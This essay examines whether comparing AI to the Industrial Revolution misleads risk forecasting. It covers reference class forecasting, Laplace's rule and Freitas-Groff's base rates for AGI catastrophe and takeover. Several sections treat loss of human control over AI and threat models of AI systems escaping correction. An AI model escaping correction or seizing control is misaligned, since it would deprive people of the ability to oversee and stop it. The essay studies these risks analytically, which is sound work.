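# Does treating AI as another industrial revolution mislead risk forecasting?

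## What the comparison claims and who makes it

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand work to machine production that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and spread to western Europe and North America during the nineteenth. Its best-known technologies were machines for spinning and weaving cotton, cheap iron, and the steam engine, which first pumped water out of mines and later drove mills, ships and railways. For most of earlier history, income per person rose so slowly that hardly anyone could have noticed within a lifetime. At a tenth of a per cent a year, income takes about seven hundred years to double. In industrial countries it came to grow at something like one or two per cent a year, which doubles it in 35 to 70 years.

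Economists class steam power, electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies, which people use across the economy and which prompt further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, contrasts them with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology too. A forecaster who agrees can use these earlier technologies as a reference class for AI, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to guide a forecast.

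Two further terms have no real counterpart in the steam age. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter. Steam boilers exploded and killed people, but steam engines did not choose their own actions. Much of the argument over the comparison is about how much weight to give that difference.

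### Size and mechanism

Someone who calls AI another industrial revolution may be making a claim about size, that AI will change the economy and daily life about as much as industrialisation did. Or they may be making a claim about mechanism, that AI will spread through society by the same slow steps. People switch between the two claims without noticing.

Only the claim about mechanism yields a risk forecast. A forecaster who knew that AI would be as big as the Industrial Revolution would know how much is at stake, but not whether the change would take eight years or eighty, who would lose work along the way, or whether anyone could halt a system that went wrong. Answering those questions requires a belief about causes. For example, new sources of power were slow to pay off because factory owners first had to rearrange their whole factories. If something similar holds back the firms that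 buy AI, they will face a similar delay, but otherwise the nineteenth-century timeline is irrelevant to AI.

A person who believes the mechanism claim should expect three things of AI:

1. Effects take decades. Firms and institutions need that long to reorganise, so the large consequences arrive well after the systems that make them possible.
2. Work changes shape but doesn't end. Machines take over tasks, people move to other tasks, and most adults still have jobs.
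3. People keep control. Owners, engineers and governments can correct AI systems or shut them down when they do harm, as their predecessors could with mills and railways.

These are separate predictions, and any one of them could fail while the others hold. AI might spread slowly and still become impossible for people to correct. It might also spread very fast and put a great many people out of work, yet remain firmly under human control.

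### The normal-technology view

The best-known case for the mechanism claim is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They ask readers to think of AI as a tool, though a very powerful one, like electricity or the internet. The word "normal" has confused some readers, but it doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They expect transformative effects to take decades, and they think people can and should stay in control without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

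In their account, researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Companies then turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work, and sometimes their laws, around them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, uses law firms as an example. A new model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and persuading firms to take up the tool en masse is diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users. On this account, most of the benefit and most of the harm come at this last stage, which moves only as fast as people adapt.

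Narayanan briefly addresses all three predictions in slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. He says that transformative effects will unfold "over decades", that in work "everything will change yet mostly stay the same", and that on catastrophic risk "we have work to do but we're on track". He predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. To show that this is plausible, he cites the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined work almost completely. His precedent for timing is the electrification of factories.

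The thesis attributes the delay to society rather than the laboratory, so news about AI models has little bearing on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tell readers that a disappointing release shouldn't make them more sympathetic to the thesis, nor a breakthrough more sceptical, since they predict slow impact even if capabilities advance quickly. Their position is consistent, but it can only be refuted by evidence from adoption and its consequences, where data arrive late.

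In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a reader can accept their argument about the economy without accepting their argument about safety, or the reverse. The economic argument, that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion, relies on the historical record. The safety argument is mainly a claim about engineering, that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right values. So the prediction that people will keep control, which bears most directly on catastrophe, relies least on history.

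Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, the middle of the range of possibilities, and don't try to attach probabilities. A median gives no information about the extremes, which include disasters, so a reader could agree with their middle case and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. In the guide, they add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that this becomes more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

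In the introduction to the original essay, the two use the Industrial Revolution to show how far ahead anyone can see. They write that at its dawn, people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Their own forecast extends only to a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they say plainly that they don't know what comes after. Their thesis therefore offers no reassurance about that later period, and it would be a mistake to quote it as if it did.

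*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a research organisation and restates the position in four theses. The first is that AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does. The third is that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that resilience, the ability of a society to absorb shocks and adapt, must become central to managing AI risk, with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) only one defence among many. The theses give no timescale in years. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had said little about self-improvement because they thought outside bottlenecks would hold regardless. By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted, and measuring progress towards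 self-improvement was first on the research agenda, though all three still doubted the usual forecasts of explosive progress.

One example from Kapoor and colleagues weakens the purely historical version of the argument. Many people observe only that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a starting point and ask whether testing could also become faster. If it could, the delay is partly a matter of policy, and an average of past delays is a weaker guide to the next one.

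### Economists who accept the size and reject the timetable

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, and China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026) reproduces the full text. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They say this could drive a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", with risks such as large-scale job displacement and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and build institutions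 to steer it.

Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman from the political left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right, and former policymakers such as Jason Furman and Gita Gopinath.

The signers liken AI to the Industrial Revolution in size but not in speed. Korinek says in the Stanford release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI may give only a few years. Brynjolfsson, China Daily reports, expects AI to raise living standards in the long run, as industrialisation and computing did, but worries about more abrupt dislocation on the way.

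In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, a conversation with Krugman, Brynjolfsson says that general-purpose technologies rarely have a big effect right away, because companies first have to rethink how they do business. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same. Their disagreement with him is largely about how long the delay will last this time, which is a narrower and more testable question than whether AI is "normal".

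The statement is full of "may" and "could", contains no probabilities and presents no evidence. Some signers have a stake in AI looking powerful. Korinek is on leave at the AI developer Anthropic, and the chief economists of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both signed. But Krugman, Furman and hundreds of academics signed too. For a forecaster, the signatures are good evidence that economists now consider a fast transformation a respectable possibility, but they aren't evidence that it will happen.

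### History as comfort

Other writers find reassurance in history. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) calls history a helpful guide to times that feel unprecedented. The full title includes the claim that "Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". A columnist in The Washington Times (2026) is less cheerful, acknowledging that progress has always brought disparities in wealth and opportunity, and sees no reason for AI to differ.

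Schlott's lesson is hard to dispute as a statement about two centuries, but it is a much weaker forecast for people alive during the change, since British wages lagged behind output for decades before they caught up. It is also an average over technologies that people could always switch off, which makes it weak evidence about one that they might not be able to switch off.

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical analogies in general. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that when people talk of a new fascism, a new Cold War and much else, they begin with uncertainty, turn to history, and come away with a story that ends reassuringly. Fascism lost, for example, and the nuclear powers managed the arms race. Nobody states the ending aloud, and Tooze thinks this is a large part of why it consoles. He asks whether anyone would invoke these stories so lightly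 if they ended in nightmare. In his view, they lead people to underestimate the danger and, above all, how new their situation is.

Tooze criticises the comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and doesn't discuss the Industrial Revolution. His worry that people choose an analogy because it is comforting could also apply to Schlott. It fits the July signers badly, because they cite the Industrial Revolution to alarm people. The worry also concerns motive, and a comforting forecast can still be correct. Tooze's argument is stronger when he names a specific difference, which is that private fortunes and borrowed money drive the AI race. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping might be harder now for that reason, which a critic can check.

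Other critics object to the reference class itself. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. A slow transformation can still be different in kind, and slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions rather than the technology. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, suggests what the difference in kind might be. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is unclear where they go when machines replace brains as well.

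Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. In the guide, they defend a causal account in which the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the AI systems and so survive any improvement in them. They deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their argument is better than "past alarms were false", and it doesn't depend on AI resembling electricity in every respect. But it does depend on those limits holding against systems that can act for themselves, and the history of steam and electricity provides no test of that.

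### What changes with the choice

The reference class a forecaster chooses for AI directly affects the estimated probability of disaster. People never lost the ability to stop steam, electricity or computing, so a forecaster who relies on that class alone will put loss of control close to zero. Few people should be that sure that AI belongs in the class. In an invented example, a forecaster is 90% confident that AI belongs with the earlier technologies, where the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, and 10% confident that it is something else, where the chance is one in ten. The total chance of disaster is about 1.1%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 10% possibility that AI is something else. Such a forecast therefore depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster leaves outside the favoured comparison.

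The opposite mistake is also harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan explains in his slides that many of the proposed defences concentrate corporate and government power, and that restricting who may have the technology makes shocks more sudden when they do come.

The speed of change also matters. Suppose a country needs ten years to notice a new kind of harm, pass a law and staff an agency to enforce it. If AI's effects build up over thirty years, the agency opens with two-thirds of the change still ahead and can learn from early mistakes, much as factory inspectors did. If they build up over five years, it opens five years after the change is over. When Korinek warns in the Stanford release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", he has the short timetable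 in mind.

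## How a forecast is drawn from a reference class

Forecasters who use a reference class look first at how past cases turned out, then at the case in front of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw why the order matters when he joined a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had needed from the same point. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later, and the curriculum was rarely used.

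Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go over budget, uses the story in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) to separate two ways of forecasting. The team had taken the inside view, reasoning from the details of its own case. The expert took the outside view in the second answer, forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases. That answer relied on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, and here the base rate of giving up was 40%. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that neglecting base rates is perhaps the major source of error in forecasting.

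Experiments show the same thing on a smaller scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who dislikes most uses of the outside view, accepts this evidence. His essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes Christmas shoppers who had made detailed plans and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while shoppers who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, so detailed planning had made the forecasts worse.

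Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a three-step procedure. The forecaster first picks a class of past projects, broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough that the projects are comparable. The forecaster then works out the distribution of their outcomes, for example what share went 10%, 30% or 80% over budget, and finally places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest 20 to 30 past projects as a minimum. They allow adjustments for what is special about the new project, but only on objective evidence, because otherwise the optimism returns.

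### Edinburgh's trams

The British government's figures for rail came from 46 projects. A planner needed to add 40% to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. In October 2004 the consultants Ove Arup applied these figures to the business case for Line 2 of Edinburgh's planned tram, which Flyvbjerg's paper describes as the first practical use of the method. The promoters expected a base cost of £255 million and had added £64 million for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup added 40% and 57% to the base cost and got £357 million and £400 million. It thought even these figures were probably low, because the planning was at such an early stage.

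Edinburgh later built a different route, so the final cost does not directly test Arup's numbers. By December 2007 the plan was a line from the airport to Newhaven for £498 million. That sum included a 15% allowance for risk but no separate addition for optimism. The planners believed the allowance gave them a 90% chance of staying within the total. The line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and ended at York Place, short of Newhaven. The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh tram inquiry report published today* (2023) gives the reported cost as £776.7 million and the public inquiry's best estimate as £835.7 million. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* notes that the budget for the whole line to Newhaven had been £545 million.

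Before the inquiry published its own estimate, Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% in real terms. That is higher than is typical for rail projects, but not extremely unusual. Adding 57% to the estimated cost would roughly have covered the overrun, though for a shorter line than the city had planned.

The planners compared their tram with past projects, but they chose ones that made a large overrun look unlikely. In 2005 they argued that a tram was "standard" civil engineering, a category with only three projects in their source, all roads. They cut the recommended addition from 44% to 24%, saying they were managing the risks well, and by 2006 they had dropped it. In their final business case, they noted that none of seven other light-rail projects had overrun by more than 25%. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's larger set of 63 light-rail projects, about 6% overran by 143% or more. At that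 rate, seven projects picked at random would include no overrun that large about 65% of the time, so the planners' seven cases were very weak evidence that one couldn't happen.

Reference class forecasting suits railways because dozens of rail projects have finished, each has a budget and a final cost in the same unit, and much the same forces raise the cost every time. The forecaster doesn't need a theory of those forces. Yudkowsky compares this sort of forecast to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar ones. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent, and that choosing a class is harder when a project involves new and unfamiliar technology. Forecasters of AI risk face both difficulties.

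### What is missing for AI

Few cases are available for estimating the base rate at which people lose control of a technology. A generous list of general-purpose technologies has perhaps two dozen entries, and a strict one has only steam, electricity and computing. Computing is an unfinished case, and AI is arguably part of it.

With so few cases, a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose each new general-purpose technology had a 5% chance of escaping human control. There would still be a 29% chance that none of 24 technologies escaped. Even if the chance per technology were 17%, there would be about a 1% chance of no escapes. The historical record makes very high rates implausible, but we can't use it to tell a rate of one in twenty from one in a thousand.

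Survivorship is a further problem, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it. Suppose a thousand civilisations each develop 24 inventions, and each invention has a 5% chance of wiping out its makers. About 290 civilisations survive, and their historians all count zero extinctions in 24 inventions, just as they would if the inventions had been harmless. The problem is smaller for milder losses of control, because people would live through many of them and write about them afterwards. The absence of any such account for steam or electricity is therefore real evidence that neither caused one.

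Which events belong in the class is also open to dispute, and more data would not necessarily settle it. The same event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone do not determine which to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the early work they usually cite is John Venn's *The Logic of Chance* (1866).

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from all drivers in the same city or from all owners of the same car. Suppose 2% of the city's drivers have an accident each year, against 10% of the owners of a certain sports car, and the insurer has no figures for drivers in both classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but neither of these classes contains the other. He thought such cases had no formal solution and that the only remedy was to collect data on the overlap.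 For AI, there are no such data to collect, because nothing in the past has been both a general-purpose technology and an agent that may become more capable than people.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, distinguishes a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the driver's probability of an accident really is. Hájek thinks this problem disappears once people accept that a probability is always conditional on something. The driver has one chance of an accident given the city and another given the car, and there is no further fact about which is the true one. The epistemological problem, which Hájek concedes remains, is which of these probabilities should guide a belief or a decision. A government may similarly have one estimate of the chance of losing control of AI given that it is a general-purpose technology, and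 another given that it is a more capable newcomer. Both estimates can be sound, and the government still has to decide which to act on.

### A worked example

The previous section's example assumed a risk of one in a thousand for ordinary technologies. To derive such a figure from history, a forecaster needs a rule for turning counts into probabilities. All inputs below are illustrative.

Suppose the forecaster counts 24 general-purpose technologies and finds that people lost control of none of them. The raw frequency is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that the 25th can't escape. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this situation. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the chance that it occurs in the next one is

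(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With s = 0 and n = 24, the result is 1/26, or about 4%.

The rule follows from an assumption about the starting point, or prior, which is what the forecaster believed before seeing any cases. Laplace assumed that every underlying rate p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. A run of 24 cases without a loss of control has probability (1 − p)²⁴, so the run makes high values of p very unlikely and leaves low ones in play. The average of p, weighted by how well each value fits the run, is

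∫ p(1 − p)²⁴ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)²⁴ dp = 1/650 ÷ 1/25 = 1/26

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With no cases at all, the rule gives one half. So the 4% doesn't reflect anything alarming in the history of steam or electricity. It is what remains of an initial fifty-fifty guess after 24 reassuring cases.

Now suppose the forecaster also takes seriously the argument that AI resembles a rival species more than a machine. The matching reference class is encounters in which a more capable group meets a less capable one, and suppose the less capable group lost control of its affairs in 60% of them. The forecaster puts a weight of 90% on the technology class and 10% on this one:

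0.9 × 3.8% + 0.1 × 60% = 3.5% + 6% = 9.5%

Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the class that the forecaster thinks probably doesn't apply.

The next table shows how the total changes with the weight and the prior. The middle column uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which puts more initial probability on rates close to 0 or 1. With this prior, the rule becomes (s + 0.5) / (n + 1), which gives 2% for the technology class. The last column uses the raw frequency of zero.

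| Weight on "more capable group" | Laplace's rule (3.8%) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior (2%) | Raw frequency (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 20.7% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 31.9% | 31.0% | 30.0% |

For someone nearly certain that AI is an ordinary technology, the choice of prior changes the forecast as much as sevenfold, as the top row shows. Once the other class has a weight of 30%, the prior hardly matters and the forecast depends mainly on the weight. The forecast also depends on how often the less capable group lost control in past encounters. If that rate were 10% instead of 60%, the forecast with weights of 90% and 10% would fall from 9.5% to 4.5%.

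The estimate also depends on how the forecaster counts technologies. If the list contains only steam, electricity and computing, and people lost control of none of them, Laplace's rule gives a 1/5, or 20%, chance of losing control of the next one. With 500 inventions and still no loss of control, the chance is about 0.2%. The history is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees such a figure should first ask how many cases went into it.

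### Published attempts

Forecasters have tried this with real classes. In 2023 Zach Freitas-Groff collected dozens of base rates for catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls the exercise rough and offers the results as starting points that other evidence should then move. The main figures for a fifty-year period are these:

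| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that a current system kills everyone | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Cars, drugs, meat and other products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
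| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a far more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and puts the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. This share does not measure loss of control in the sense used here, because people might still direct the systems that manage the resources.

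The row for past inventions is the closest to the comparison with steam and electricity. Freitas-Groff used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and warns that the result depends heavily on it, since nobody has ever observed a human extinction. Someone also has to decide which inventions would have seemed threatening beforehand. A separate calculation finds how high the true rate of extinction could be before humanity's chance of surviving this long fell below 1%. That limit is 5.5% per invention on one way of counting and 49% on another, so even the class that looks most natural for AI rules out very little.

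The averages also depend heavily on how they are calculated. For the same data in the species row, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7%, but the geometric mean, found by multiplying the figures together and taking a root, is 0.5%. A range from one in 10,000 to one in six is too wide to guide government spending, but it counts against claims that history makes the risk negligible or makes disaster the likely outcome.

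Tom Davidson used similar mathematics for a different question, when AGI will arrive. He wrote his report, on what he calls semi-informative priors, for the funder Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting transformative AI*, by Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's co-chief executive, summarises it. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation when AI research began, which he assumes by default was in 1956. Each year this person learns only how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much labour and computing power they have used, and whether they have succeeded. The problem resembles an old puzzle about the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far, with each year of failure to build AGI taking the place of a sunrise.

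After 65 years of failure, Laplace's rule alone gives a 15/81 chance, or about 19%, of success within the next fifteen years. It also gives a one-half chance of success in the first year of research, which is absurd for a hard problem. Davidson's central estimate, made in 2021, is lower, at 8% by 2036. It rises to 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The ranges are wide, from 1% to 18% for 2036 and from 5% to 35% for 2100.

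Karnofsky uses these figures to test where the burden of proof lies. People have tried to build AGI for only a few decades, and investment is rising fast, so a large share of all the effort ever made will fall in the coming decades. Failure so far is therefore weak evidence that future attempts will fail. This is a good answer to the objection that "people have been promising this since the 1950s", but it doesn't replace examining the systems themselves. The isolated forecaster is deliberately told nothing about what AI can do, and so would count the years since 2021 only as more time, money and computing power spent without success, whatever advances short of AGI they brought. The estimate also doesn't include the chance that AGI would escape control.

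### Objections to the method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor place forecasts along a spectrum. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. For car accidents, the choice of data might move the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI is so far removed from these cases that it has no reference class, and they think nobody should estimate its probability for policy.

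Narayanan and Kapoor reject the Industrial Revolution as a reference class, though they are the two writers most associated with comparing AI to it. They also reject animal extinctions and mass-casualty accidents, which other people have tried. They think none of these classes helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If so, the history of steam and electricity can't support a risk estimate of 0.1% any more than one of 10%. Anyone who argues that the risk is tiny because people have always kept control of their machines is relying on the class that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

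Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would help. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Success at predicting elections is therefore almost no evidence of skill at estimating rare disasters.

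Freitas-Groff responds to such objections by arguing that some reference classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. It would be odd to demand more of the exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a figure has none of the authority of an insurer's estimate, but they accept that past catastrophes and breakthroughs offer qualitative insight. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on prevention, whether or not they write down a probability.

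In a 2005 exchange on the extropy-chat mailing list, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant proposed forecasting an event that has no obvious reference class by collecting all past predictions of unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Another objected that if the class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view. The proposal would produce a number, but it would pool prophecies of the apocalypse with physicists' early warnings about atomic weapons, and their average isn't much use for judging a particular warning.

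Yudkowsky called disputes over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". One blogger had grouped the idea that AI will transform the world with beliefs in a coming new age, which had allegedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson instead used growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, and projected that in the next one it would double every week or two. Yudkowsky could have offered the origin of life as another precedent. Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their chosen precedent, and they have no rule for choosing one beforehand. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes, even if the resulting predictions are vague.

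Hanson protested in the comments that he had offered many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He also denied that there are two separate methods. He argued that every forecast uses abstractions, which should be judged by how well grounded they are and how they have performed before. "Self-improving intelligence" is an abstraction too, with less of a record than "economic growth". His reply is fair, because Yudkowsky shows that forecasts from a handful of unlike cases don't deserve the trust that people give to forecasts of homework deadlines and tram budgets, but he doesn't show that causal stories about AI deserve more trust than those cases do.

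Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, complains in *Taboo “Outside View”* that people now use "outside view" for almost anything, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and plain suspicion of weird ideas, as well as reference classes. The experiments supported reference classes, but people treat them as support for the other methods too. He wants people to drop the phrase and name the method they are using. One reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful concept, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Another reader still found it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo agreed that asking people what they mean was sensible, but he still wanted them to drop the phrase.

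Kokotajlo describes an analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the similarities weak. By that test, "AI is another industrial revolution" is an analogy, because there has been only one Industrial Revolution. Adding electricity and computing brings the sample to three, far fewer than the 20 to 30 cases that Flyvbjerg and Budzier ask for. Forecasters can use an analogy to decide what to look for, such as factories that take decades to reorganise, but they can't get a base rate from it.

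### Why forecasters still disagree

A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022 suggests that missing information is not the only reason people disagree about AI risk. AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about risks to humanity's survival, and few changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. As Narayanan and Kapoor report the results, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among the experienced forecasters was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

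The institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Months of argument had barely changed anyone's mind, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments is a poor explanation. Forecasters can disagree widely even when they accept the same historical facts. In the worked example, a forecaster who gives the "more capable group" class a weight of 1% arrives at 4.4%, and one who gives it 50% arrives at 32%.

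Some of those differences concern history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) analyse the debate over whether AGI will transform society, not whether the result would be good. They call the two camps transformationalists and skeptics, and find that they disagree less about the technology than about how technological change works. Each camp has to take a position on whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether progress tends to accelerate, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini doubt that science can prove any of the answers.

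Fisher and Severini's best example is the long disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis over the history of complexity and technology. Kurzweil drew much of his data from Modis, but he sees exponential growth, with each new technology taking over as the last one levels off. Modis sees the middle of a single S-shaped curve that will soon flatten. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so the record to date fits both views. Some of Modis's own curves have failed. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but by the time Fisher and Severini wrote, use in the United States was around 92%. On the exponential side, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal and predicted in the 1900s that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

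Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, who must defend a position on all three questions. That seems right for people who call the transformation inevitable. It is less fair to someone who gives it a 10% chance, because a confident skeptic also needs a theory of history in which the old limits on the speed of change still hold. Research can test parts of that theory. Historians can find out why factories took so long to profit from electricity, and economists can measure whether the same obstacles are slowing firms that now buy AI.

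## Why steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity

American manufacturers probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling power from a station in New York. Output per hour in American factories didn't jump until the 1920s. This delay of about forty years is the best-known precedent for the slow effects that the normal-technology view expects from AI. Whether AI will follow the same pattern depends on what caused the delay.

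### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs the change to electric power in factories largely from what engineers wrote at the time. In most factories before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. When the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room and sometimes in the whole factory. Estimates of the power needed just to turn the shafts range from a third to three-quarters of what the engine supplied.

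At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts. The arrangement suited mill owners who wanted power from a distant dam. It also suited small workshops, because small steam engines wasted a lot of coal. A large factory with a good steam engine would usually have paid more for its power after switching.

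During the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. One department could now shut down while the others kept working, and a firm could put its workshops in separate wings that belts from a central shaft could hardly have reached. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost, which gave owners whose steam engines still worked little reason to switch quickly.

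Under the final arrangement, called unit drive, every machine had its own motor. Power costs alone were a weak reason to adopt it. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so one modest motor can drive the group, whereas separate motors must each be large enough for their own machine's peak load. Firms that chose unit drive often had to buy five to seven times as much motor capacity.

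Factories gained far more from the new layout. With no shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes above them. Roofs could be lighter and have skylights, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room of them. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric driving. They said output had often risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were enthusiasts describing their own factories, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Still, engineers were discussing the main benefit of electricity about twenty years before most factories gained it.

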